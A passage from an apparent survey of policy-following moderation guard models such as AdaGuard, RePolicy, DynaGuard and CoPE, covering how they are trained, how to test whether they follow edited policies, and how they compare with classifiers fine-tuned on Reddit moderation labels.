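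After ordinary training on these examples, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for partly correct lists. A perfect list earns 1 and an unreadable answer earns −1. A list with the wrong rules, but in the right order, earns

R = −0.5 + 1.25 × F,

where F is the F1 between the listed rules and the rules actually broken. Long answers lose a little more. Suppose an agent broke rules 3 and 7. If the guard lists only rule 3, F is 0.67 and the reward is 0.33. If it lists 3, 7 and 9, F is 0.8 and the reward is 0.5. If it lists only rule 9, the reward is −0.5. A reward for "safe" or "unsafe" alone would have given all three answers full marks.

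This stage made little difference, and most of what AdaGuard learned came from the examples. On AdaGuard's own test, the stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 88.4 to 89.5 percent but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 89.9 to 89.3 percent.

Feng and colleagues built AdaGuard by further training Qwen3Guard, a fixed-taxonomy guard, so their results also show that such a guard can learn to follow written policies. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judged 59.0 percent of the test cases correctly with the policy in its prompt, where guessing would give 50 percent. Afterwards it judged 89.3 percent correctly. The results on DynaBench make it less clear how far this ability extends.

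| Model | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8 billion | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaGuard, 0.6 billion | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each outscored the other on the test that came with its own training data. On the other guard's test, AdaGuard scored 6 points below GPT-5.2 and DynaGuard 12 points below, though GPT-5.2 is a prompted general model that had trained for neither test. The 0.6-billion-parameter AdaGuard did well on its own test but barely better than chance on DynaGuard's test, DynaBench. Apparently it learned to judge one kind of record but not to read policies in general. A forum considering a very small guard therefore has reason to be wary of the developer's own test results.

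All the results come from single runs. The tests also differ in content as well as policy, since DynaBench consists of conversations and AdaGuard's test mostly of agents' actions. But an operator's content will also differ from the developer's training data, and the comparison with GPT-5.2 suggests that this difference can eliminate a small guard's lead.

### Choosing the policy from a library

In the work described so far, the operator always knew which policy to supply. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to choose the policy itself. Like AdaGuard, the guard judges records of software agents.

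The guard first receives a short description of each policy's scope. It selects up to five policies to read in full, then gives its reasoning and a verdict of safe or unsafe. CourtGuard also retrieves policy text, but selects it by similarity in meaning. RePolicy learns from feedback which policy applies.

The guard's training data, PolicyTraj-20K, contains more than 20,000 synthetic records, each paired with the policy that applies, a verdict and an explanation. During training, the right policy appeared among 15 to 35 candidates. Some of the others were real policies for unrelated tasks, and about nine on average were decoys. The researchers shuffled the order and changed the identifiers each time so the guard couldn't memorize that "Policy 1" was usually correct. They trained the guard first on 5,000 demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, 60 percent of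 the reward was for the right verdict, 30 percent for finding the right policy and 10 percent for a valid format.

Across six benchmarks of agent safety, RePolicy had an average F1 of 88.15. DynaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version, given the same policy library, scored 76.52. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general models, scored 84.17, but it received only a general instruction to judge safety and none of the policies, so the comparison doesn't show that RePolicy is better at following policies. One of the six benchmarks contains only unsafe cases, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it.

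Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, which raised the average from 58.47 to 86.95. Reinforcement learning added 1.20 points. It also raised the share of cases in which the guard found the right policy from about 94.4 to 98.5 percent, but the number of policies the guard picked per case rose from 1.9 to 3.2. A choice counted as correct if it included the right policy, so some of this gain may come from picking more policies. The guard still chose the decoys less than 1 percent of the time.

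With a library, an amendment can fail in a new way, because the policy's description may be out of date. If the forum adds dosage advice to a policy whose description still mentions only buying and selling, the guard may never open that policy for a post about doses, so the forum would have to update the description along with the rule. Jiang and colleagues assume that the library contains a suitable policy and doesn't change, and they leave conflicts between policies for future work.

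### What the training still fixes in advance

A policy-following guard lets an operator rewrite the policy, but the developer's choices still limit where it can be used.

Language is one such limit. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested CoPE only in English, although its base model handles other languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general-knowledge questions in a chat. With high reasoning effort, the larger version answered 83.5 percent correctly in German and 60.2 percent in Yoruba. These scores don't measure how well it applies a policy in either language, but a forum with Yoruba speakers has reason to test this. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small guard that accepts custom policies and is designed for several languages and for images. The original CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard accept only text.

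A guard's output format is harder to change than its policy. Because CoPE returns only 0 or 1, a forum that merged its twenty policies into one prompt couldn't tell which of them a post had broken, so it would have to run the guard once per policy. Shieldstral has a similar restriction. To apply a policy for the social network Bluesky with ten harm labels, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran it ten times on each post, each time with the full policy and a different question. *SingGuard* avoids this by having the guard answer with category names from the policy in force, so a new category can appear in the output as soon as it is added to the policy. The input format can also be restrictive, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, which works properly only with OpenAI's harmony prompt format.

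Policy length matters most for the smallest guards. On DynaBench, the 1.7-billion-parameter DynaGuard fell below 50 percent accuracy at 35 rules, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions handled policies of up to 91 rules, the longest in the test. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* reports that OpenAI's guard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens but seems to work best with 400 to 600. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, a successor to CoPE, accepts up to 256,000 tokens of input, but it may not apply all of a long policy. The forum's drug policy is roughly 300 tokens, short enough for any of these guards.

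CoPE's least visible limit is the range of harm areas in its training data. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect it to handle any policy between the permissive and strict extremes it has seen in a given area. That covers many amendments, such as a new exception to a ban on drug sales. But advice on doses isn't a drug sale, however strictly someone defines selling. CoPE will still return a 0 or a 1 for every post under the forum's version 2, and its output won't show that the new rule lies outside the areas it trained on.

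## Testing whether a guard follows the new text

The forum can edit the policy without retraining the guard, but it still has to test whether the guard now catches dosage advice. Its old labels mark dosage posts as allowed, so it needs new labels before it can trust any score. In its documentation for CoPE-B-A4B, Zentropi discourages zero-shot use, meaning use on a policy without training examples labeled under that policy, for high-stakes moderation decisions that nobody reviews.

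### How many posts to label

Suppose the forum wants to know the guard's recall to within 3 percentage points. If the guard catches a share r of n violating posts, the 95 percent margin of error is about

E = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n),

so the forum needs

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / E²

violating posts. With an expected recall of 0.9 and a margin of 0.03, n is 384. If recall turns out to be only 72 percent, the same 384 posts give a margin of 4.5 points.

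Recall is measured only on violations, so harmless posts don't count toward the 384. Because 2.5 percent of posts violate version 2 of the drug policy, the forum has to label about 15,400 random posts to find that many violations. At the 8.3 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, this costs about $1,280.

However, only about 77 of the 384 violations would be dosage advice. A guard that caught 90 percent of the drug sales and 75 percent of the dosage advice would have an overall recall of 87 percent, which this test can barely distinguish from 90 percent. The forum would need 384 dosage posts to measure recall on the new rule alone with the same margin. Dosage posts make up 0.5 percent of traffic, so the forum would have to label about 77,000 posts, for $6,400.

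| Margin at 90% recall | Violations needed | Random posts to label, all drug violations | Random posts to label, dosage advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 96 | 3,800 | 19,200 |
| 3 points | 384 | 15,400 | 77,000 |
| 1 point | 3,457 | 138,000 | 691,000 |

Published tests can be much smaller than this. In the drug results for CoPE-B-A4B, every model's recall is a multiple of one thirtieth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that Zentropi tested on about 30 violations. CoPE-B-A4B's recall was 90 percent. If it caught 27 of 30 violations, its true recall could plausibly be from 74 to 97 percent.

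A small test can still rule out the worst outcome. A guard that ignored the new rule and had not already been trained to flag dosage advice would flag hardly any dosage posts. If the guard being tested flags 18 out of 20, its recall is probably at least 70 percent, and the forum can move to a larger test.

### Targeted sampling and its bias

The forum can find test posts with the same filter it used to collect training examples. If one in ten posts that mention a drug gives dosage advice, finding the 384 cases costs about $320.

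The filter saves work, but it biases the test, usually in the guard's favor, because the guard probably has more trouble with the slang that the filter misses. Suppose the filter covers 80 percent of dosage advice, and the guard catches 90 percent of the posts the filter covers and 40 percent of the rest. The test would show a recall of 90 percent, but the true figure is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40, or 80 percent. Choosing posts by the guard's own scores is worse, because the sample would then contain mostly violations that the guard already detects.

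To check for this bias, the forum can also label a random sample of the posts that the filter left out. In this example, the filter leaves out 960,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 give dosage advice, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about five. Finding five would be consistent with anywhere from 300 to 2,200 missed posts a day, so the filter might be missing 7 percent of dosage advice or more than a third. That estimate is too imprecise to correct the recall figure, but the posts found would give the forum real examples of slang to add to the filter.

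Precision measured on the filtered posts would be too high, because violations are twenty times as common among them as in ordinary traffic. The forum should instead estimate precision by labeling a random sample of the posts that the guard flags in ordinary traffic. This takes little labeling, because every flagged post counts toward the estimate. If precision is about 90 percent, 384 flagged posts give a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

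### Four paired tests

A guard can score well on the new rule without using its text. If it is already strongly disposed to flag drug content, it may have flagged dosage advice even under version 1, which allowed such advice. The forum would see excellent recall after the amendment and discover the problem only when it tried to relax the rule. A paired test, in which the forum runs the same post under two policies that differ by one change and compares the verdicts, can reveal the problem sooner.

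| Change to the policy | Example | What a guard that follows the policy should do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole policy | Ask about "Anyone near Leeds selling? I can pay tonight." with no rules in the prompt | Allow the post |
| Delete only the violated rule | Take out the ban on dosage advice and ask about "Take half of what your friends take." | Stop flagging this post and go on flagging the one from Leeds |
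| Reorder the rules | Put the ban on dosage advice before the ban on sales | Keep every verdict |
| Reword without changing the meaning | Replace "how much of a drug to take, or how often" with "the amount or frequency of a drug dose" | Keep every verdict |

For the deletion test, the forum has to remove the definition of dosage advice and the matching example along with the rule, or the prompt will still imply that such advice is forbidden. The test post must also break no other rule. A post that offers pills for sale and says how many to take would still violate the ban on selling after the dosage rule is gone.

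The reordering and rewording tests need no labels, because if the verdict on a post changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. But a guard that ignored the policy would pass both tests, and a guard that allowed everything would appear to pass all four. The forum should therefore run all four together and, in the removal and deletion tests, count only posts that the guard flagged under the full policy.

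Deleting a rule simulates a policy becoming looser. The forum's amendment made its policy stricter, so the forum should also test the other direction by checking that the guard allows dosage posts under version 1 and flags them as violations under version 2.

### What happened when the violated rule was gone

DynaGuard's developers trained it on thousands of varied policies but didn't systematically pair the same conversation with contradictory ones. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether DynaGuard would reverse a verdict when they removed the rule behind it. They compared the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard with Qwen3-4B, a general model, which they ran with and without written reasoning. The test cases came from DynaBench, whose policies average 13.8 rules.

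With no policy in the prompt, Qwen3-4B (with and without reasoning) and DynaGuard almost always answered "safe", which is correct when nothing is forbidden. When Li and colleagues deleted only the rules that a conversation broke, the verdict correctly changed to safe in 64 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82 percent for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, and 36 percent for DynaGuard. DynaGuard usually kept flagging conversations that broke none of the remaining rules, and a team that tested only with the whole policy removed would have missed this.

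If the same rate applied on the forum after the ban on dosage advice was lifted, the guard would still flag about 2,900 of the 4,500 dosage posts it had flagged each day under the ban.

The 64 percent for Qwen3-4B needs a caveat, because this model rarely flagged anything. Its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9 percent. The number of correct flags follows from accuracy and F1. If TP is the share of all items that a model correctly flags,

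TP = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

Qwen3-4B correctly flagged about 7 percent of all items, so some of its correct "safe" verdicts after the deletion may be for conversations it had never flagged. This objection doesn't apply to the version with reasoning. It correctly flagged about 21 percent of all items, more than DynaGuard's 18 percent, and still dropped far more of its flags when the rule was deleted.

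Some of the remaining rules may also have overlapped with the deleted one, in which case "unsafe" was still a defensible answer. Such overlap would lower every model's score, but it can't easily explain a 46-point gap between two models on the same cases.

Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard as a guard eroded its ability to reason about policies. But they didn't test the 8-billion-parameter model without that training, so the comparison can't separate its effect from other differences between the models. They also didn't test CoPE or AdaGuard, whose training data does include the same content under conflicting policies.

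### Reordering the rules

Li and colleagues ran the reordering test on 2,000 cases in which exactly one rule determines the correct label. They changed the order of the rules and recorded how often a model's verdict stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
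| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy alone would have hidden most of the effect of rule order. One in nine verdicts from Qwen3-4B with reasoning depended on the order of the rules, but its accuracy barely changed because the verdicts that became wrong and those that became right nearly canceled out. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, changed its verdict on a third of the cases and became more accurate.

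Written reasoning helped Qwen3-4B in both the deletion and the reordering tests, but it takes time. Li and colleagues designed their own guard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), to get the benefit without the delay. They first had a larger model write reasoning for each training example in stages, covering what the user wants, which rules are relevant, and a verdict that cites the broken rules by number. LPG, which has 4 billion parameters, takes ten internal steps, four for the user's intent and six for the rules. At each step, the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, goes back in as input where the next word would normally go. LPG then writes only the verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

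During training, LPG learns to match the internal state that a teacher model reaches after going through the written reasoning, just before its verdict. Without this part of the training, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. LPG also learns to reconstruct a short summary of the reasoning from its ten steps, so that the steps retain information about the rules.

To prevent LPG from relying on the order of the rules, Li and colleagues gave each training example a newly drawn and shuffled list of 4 to 10 rules. But when an example was unsafe, they always included the rule it broke. The training data would therefore seldom contain harmful content that the listed rules allow, which is the situation in the deletion test.

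LPG was tested on an altered version of DynaBench, with the rules shuffled in half of the cases and the violated rules deleted in 30 percent of the unsafe ones. Separate results for deletion and reordering weren't reported. LPG's accuracy on this mixture was 72.2 percent and DynaGuard-8B's was 71.8, a difference of about two conversations in 543. The stronger evidence for LPG is that its accuracy dropped only 1.7 points from the 73.9 percent it scored on the original test, while the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard fell from 71.8 to 59.5 percent.

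### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Rewording is harder to test than reordering, because the new text may differ slightly in meaning. If "must not" becomes "should avoid", a changed verdict may be correct. A model may also give different verdicts when it receives the identical prompt twice, so a changed verdict after rewording may not be due to the wording.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, dealt with both problems. They studied prompted general models that judge whether a software agent's actions comply with a safety policy. For each rewrite of the policy, a separate model either changed the sentence structure, replaced words with others of equal force ("must not" with "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions into their own section at the front. Three people then compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including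 scope, exceptions, and what the policy prescribes by default. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three people agreed that none of the six had changed.

To measure ordinary inconsistency, they ran each original prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's answers as repeatable as possible. They call the share of conflicting pairs of verdicts jitter. The effect of the wording is what remains after subtracting it:

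excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − jitter.

The researchers also wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same risks. The strict one might forbid "any violation", and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one should change verdicts from unsafe to safe.

| Model | Jitter | Excess flips, sentence structure | Excess flips, vocabulary | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Excess flips, all three | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
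|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models. The forum's drug policy has four exceptions, so this result is a reason to keep the same layout when the rules change. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model in the study, had no excess flips.

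Jitter matters as much to users as excess flips. After a rewrite, about 8 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed, compared with about 4 percent of Claude Haiku's. GPT-5.4-mini still has the lower excess because many of its verdicts changed even when the prompt stayed the same. Li and colleagues didn't subtract jitter in their reordering test, so it may account for some of the changes they found.

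The models Weng and colleagues tested clearly respond to what the policy means. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts, and across all five models, 515 of the 516 changes went in the right direction. No cosmetic rewrite produced more than 10.4 percent excess flips. The paper concludes that the models respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength and can't tell them apart, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

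The wording effect can still be larger than the effect of an ordinary amendment. The forum's ban on dosage advice changes the correct label of only 0.5 percent of posts. If the same edit also tidied up the exceptions, and that changed 3 percent of verdicts, most of the differences between the old and new results would come from the tidying. The rate would probably be lower on a forum, where most posts are obviously harmless, than in a study that deliberately included many ambiguous records. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole effect, because excess flips on the clear records still ranged from 2.7 to 6.5 percent for the four smaller models.

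A changed verdict can also be an improvement. In one clear case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but a model judged the refusal unsafe every time. When the researchers moved an exception unrelated to the case, the verdict changed to safe. The new verdict was correct by luck, and the change still showed that the model was inconsistent. Paired tests can't replace a labeled test set because they measure only whether verdicts are consistent, not whether they are correct.

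Text that isn't part of the rules can also affect a guard's verdicts. Adding version numbers and notes about review committees to the policy changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of this may be jitter, but an operator who numbers policy versions can easily avoid the risk by keeping the numbers in a separate log instead of the prompt.

#### The most sensitive model depends on the policy

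The researchers repeated the experiment with a second, differently structured policy. Of the four smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the first policy but the most sensitive under the second. The models also tended to change their verdicts on different records. For any two models, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20 percent of the records where at least one did.

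An operator therefore can't assume that a model chosen from a published ranking will be stable under another policy. Posts that confused one model also may not be a good test of its replacement. The study covers only English policies, and none of them has hundreds of clauses, as a large platform's might. It also leaves out specialized guards.

The forum can run the rewording test on its own policy with little work. People have to confirm that the two wordings mean the same thing, but they don't have to label the posts. Weng and colleagues calculate that 300 records give a better than 85 percent chance of detecting an excess of 5 points. A random sample of 300 posts, however, would contain about seven violations and few borderline cases, so almost no verdicts would change under any wording. Posts that mention drugs, or that received middling scores, would make a harder test.

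### Zentropi's steerability benchmark

Zentropi's steerability benchmark gives each model a single score for how it responds to the policy text. GPT-5.4 scored well above Claude Opus 4.6, and Llama Guard 4 scored close to zero. Zentropi has a commercial interest in the results, and its own CoPE was trained on contradictory policies, which is very close to the skill the benchmark measures. CoPE may therefore benefit here as AdaGuard and DynaGuard did on their own tests. These concerns apply less to the comparison between GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama Guard 4, because Zentropi makes none of them.

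The benchmark does measure something that ordinary accuracy doesn't. On Zentropi's test of accuracy under unfamiliar policies, CoPE-B-A4B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.81 against 0.78), but its steerability is lower (0.634 against 0.777). Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b both have an F1 of 0.75, but their steerability scores are 0.516 and 0.724. A model can get a high F1 if most of the test posts violate nearly any reasonable policy. It needs steerability to correctly classify posts that some policies allow and others prohibit, and those are the posts that an amendment affects.

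The scores are weaker evidence about the effect of model size. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so comparing their scores can't show whether a larger model is more steerable. Llama Guard 4's score shows that 12 billion parameters aren't enough to make a model steerable when training has fixed its categories, but it doesn't show what a model of that size could do with different training. Zentropi raised its score from 0.634 with CoPE-B-A4B to 0.766 with CoPE-B-S1 and attributes the gain to training data that covers more safety domains. The two models also differ in design, so the extra domains may not account for the whole gain.

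A fairer test of size would compare models that had the same training. The two DynaGuards in Li and colleagues' experiments come close. On the altered version of DynaBench, with its shuffled and deleted rules, the 8-billion-parameter model judged 71.8 percent of cases correctly and the 4-billion-parameter model 59.5 percent. The alterations don't account for the whole gap, since the larger model is also better on the original DynaBench. But on the 2,000 cases with a single decisive rule, in their original order, the two were almost level, at 81.7 and 81.0 percent. A forum that compared them only on such a test would choose the smaller model and might not discover its lower accuracy on altered policies until the next time it deleted a rule.

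## Accuracy when the policy is settled and labels exist

Suppose the forum keeps version 2 of its drug policy for two years. By then its moderators have decided tens of thousands of cases, and a prompt that anyone can edit in minutes is no longer much of an advantage. A guard that passes every steerability test may be less accurate than a classifier trained on those decisions.

### Fifteen Reddit communities

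In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of models with and without fine-tuning on 150,000 comments from 15 large Reddit communities. Moderators had removed about half of the comments. For each community, they fine-tuned three small models on 8,000 comments and tested them on 2,000 others. Every model, fine-tuned or not, received the comment, the one before it and the community's rules, and had to answer True or False.

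| Model | Trained on the community's labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo | Yes | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 77.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 72.5% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 65.8% | 76.3% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 65.8% | 77.0% | 43.3% |
| Command R+ | No | 60.5% | 85.5% | 22.8% |
| Mistral NeMo | No | 61.3% | 81.5% | 27.2% |

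Zhan and colleagues report that the small trained models led by an average of 11.5 percent in accuracy and 25.7 percent in recall. The two Mistral rows are more informative because the model and prompt are the same in both. Training on the labels raised accuracy by almost 17 points and nearly tripled recall.

Some of the difference in recall comes only from how strict the models are. GPT-4o's recall fell from 55.7 to 44.7 percent between its May and August 2024 releases, while its accuracy fell by just two points. But a stricter guard usually has higher recall and lower precision. The trained Mistral caught far more violations than GPT-4o at about the same precision, so it was better at distinguishing violations from acceptable comments.

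None of these models could have removed comments without human review. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5 percent of comments in popular communities are antisocial. At that rate, 1,000 comments would include 50 violations. The trained Mistral would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 210 other comments, while GPT-4o would catch 22 and wrongly flag about 130. Roughly one in six of either model's flags would be correct.

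Adding two or four labeled examples to the prompt hardly helped. In the five communities where the large models did best, it never changed GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 1.6 points. But the researchers picked the examples at random, so most had little to do with the comment under review.

### Comparisons with newer models

All the models in that study date from 2024. Few later comparisons include both a recent general model and a classifier trained on the same labels.

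*CompliBench* (2026) tests whether models can detect when a company's chatbot breaks its guidelines. A small judge fine-tuned for the task beat GPT-5 at detecting violations in every domain tested. It also beat Gemini 3 Pro on airline conversations, with a conversation-level accuracy of 51.5 percent, although Gemini was the strongest general model in healthcare and insurance. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models at sorting Reddit replies to misinformation into belief, fact-checking and other. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, outscored every zero-shot model, though its macro-F1 was only 0.62.

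In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, with the social network Bluesky's short definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84 to 98 percent of posts. On rudeness, the hardest of the three, agreement was 84 to 91 percent, about the same as the 83 to 92 percent between pairs of human raters, which leaves a trained classifier little room to improve on the prompted models.

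Rules specific to one community are much harder to apply. *PluRule* tests whether a model can name the rule a comment breaks, if any, using 2,885 rules from 1,989 Reddit communities. Half of the comments break none, so a model that always answers "none" gets 50 percent. GPT-5.2 got 57.7 percent with high reasoning effort and the most helpful context. The 2024 results show the same pattern: GPT-4o caught 66 percent of removed comments in r/movies but only 13 percent in r/askscience. A newer model is therefore likely to close the gap in detecting rudeness long before it closes the gap in judging answers to science questions.

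OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its own guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one where the risk is complex. It gives no scores for such classifiers, but it reports gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 on two public benchmarks, ToxicChat and a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. For comparison on ToxicChat, Hugging Face's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* describes a Google model with under a billion parameters that was fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training labels.

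| Model | F1, ToxicChat | F1, 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, trained on ToxicChat's labels | 82.2% | not reported |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% |

The small trained model scores highest on ToxicChat, but only by one to three points over OpenAI's models. Toxicity in chatbot queries is a familiar kind of harm, closer to rudeness on Bluesky than to violations of r/askscience's rules.

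### What past decisions add to the written rules

A trained classifier can outperform a prompted model because moderators follow unwritten habits. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits in 97 Reddit communities, using the same archive of removed comments as Zhan and colleagues. BERT, fine-tuned separately for each community, had an average F1 of 0.81. ChatGPT's was 0.70 when the prompt named the community and 0.68 when it also included the community's rules.

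To find out what the classifiers had learned, Kim and colleagues trained a variant of BERT that can score short phrases on their own. In r/Games, the names of certain games and companies raised the predicted chance of removal. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, presumably because it added little to the discussion. No written rule clearly covers such criticism. In r/fantasyfootball, the phrase "should I use" predicted removal, probably because the community bans threads about a member's own team. ChatGPT's F1 in r/fantasyfootball was 0.48 even with the rules, compared with 0.82 for BERT.

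Part of BERT's lead may come from how Kim and colleagues built the dataset. The removed comments span about ten months, but those that were not removed come from October and November 2016, so a classifier could have learned to recognize the news of those two months.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which keeps the model and the rules fixed and adds only past decisions. A decision model called Jev received either the written rules alone or the rules plus the five most similar past cases with their outcomes. Its score is the share of items for which it named the right rule or correctly answered that none applied.

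| Test | Rules only | Rules and five past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| *PluRule* test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% |

Mazzoni and Failla also ran the Facebook test in reverse, adding the written policy to the cases while keeping the possible answers the same. The score went from 50.9 to 50.8 percent, so the policy text made no measurable difference once Jev had five similar decisions. Laya, an open-source decision model, benefited much less from the cases, and its score fell slightly on the six Reddit communities.

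So a forum may not have to train anything to benefit from its labels. In *Case as Judge*, a zero-shot model had a recall of 56 percent on hateful content, and adding a fixed set of examples raised it to 65 percent. Fine-tuning reached 85 percent, and the paper's own system, which looks up similar past cases, reached 90 percent. These results also explain why random examples did so little for GPT-4o. A moderator's ruling on a joke is little help in judging a comment on web links. But a library of cases goes out of date when the policy changes, just as training labels do.

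If a forum's moderators always remove a certain kind of post, the forum can also add a sentence about it to the prompt. Reddit has a partial version of this, an optional tool that judges posts against the "intent" of a community's rules, though a model that sees only the wording has to guess that intent. The tool has been tested in over 700 communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026).

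### Habits the forum may not want

Labels also include mistakes, which a classifier learns. Reddit moderators often remove comments that criticize them. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without any criticism, then ran them through classifiers for 60 communities. Sixteen of the classifiers flagged all 50. These classifiers may have matched what moderators do, even though few communities would write down a rule against mentioning moderators. In about a third of communities, moderators had removed more than 80 percent of comments containing the word.

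*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 mostly political or controversial Reddit communities and found that bots took 44 percent of them. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Human moderators often reverse such removals, but a dataset that records only whether a comment had disappeared after a day will include any they hadn't reversed by then. Nearly 40 percent of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had acted on an entire thread, so their labels may be unrelated to their content.

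Human moderators also disagreed with one another in about one case in seven. Alipour and colleagues treated the last decision as correct, gave six language models each community's rules, and asked them to predict that decision. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed cases and 0.51 on disputed ones, which is about what random guessing would score on a balanced sample.

The forum's two years of removals are not equivalent to the "high-quality" labels that OpenAI's statement is about. To get those, the forum would have to exclude automatic and bulk removals and review a sample of the rest.

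### When the benchmark has a different policy

The labels in every benchmark reflect the policy its annotators applied. A model that faithfully follows a different policy will lose points wherever the two policies differ, while a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels won't lose points for this reason.

The earlier bound on error rates shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a benchmark's labels depart from the forum's policy on 10 percent of items. A guard that applied the policy perfectly would score 90 percent on the benchmark, while a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels, and wrong on 5 percent of them, would score 95 percent. A forum that chose by benchmark score would pick the classifier over the perfect guard, even though the classifier would be wrong on 5 to 15 percent of items under the forum's own policy.

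OpenAI had this problem with its own data. To test its models on the 2022 set, it had to adapt one of its current internal policies, because the policy had changed since people labeled the set. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on its internal policies, whereas T5-Large learned directly from the benchmark's labels. That difference could alone account for a lead of one to three points.

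*SLM-Mod* has a similar problem, which Zhan and colleagues don't discuss. Moderators made the decisions in 2016 and early 2017, but the researchers fetched the rules from Reddit about seven years later. If a community had relaxed a rule in the meantime, GPT-4o would have been marked wrong for applying the relaxed version. The small models were also given the newer rules, but they had been trained on 8,000 decisions made under the old ones. Many edits to Reddit rules only change punctuation, so the effect on the comparison may be small.

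Larger mismatches between training and test data can also make a trained classifier much less accurate. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) trained the same small model, RoBERTa, on different collections of toxic text and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat's own labels had an F1 of 72.1 percent. The best of the other collections gave 51.6 percent, and a combination of them gave 42.7 percent. The collections differ in content as well as in their definitions of toxicity, so not all of the loss comes from policy.

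One remedy is to relabel the benchmark. Suleymanov and colleagues flipped labels that contradicted the policies they were testing. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabeled 32,460 items from nine datasets, including ToxicChat and OpenAI's 2022 set, under one list of 15 categories. The shared labels make guards easier to compare, but they still follow someone else's policy rather than the reader's own.

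With less work, the forum can run both guards on its own recent posts and have moderators judge the posts on which they disagree, using the current text and without seeing the old labels. If the moderators' decisions follow the text, the classifier has learned something the forum no longer wants, but if they match the classifier's, the text is missing a rule.

### A classifier trained under another community's rules

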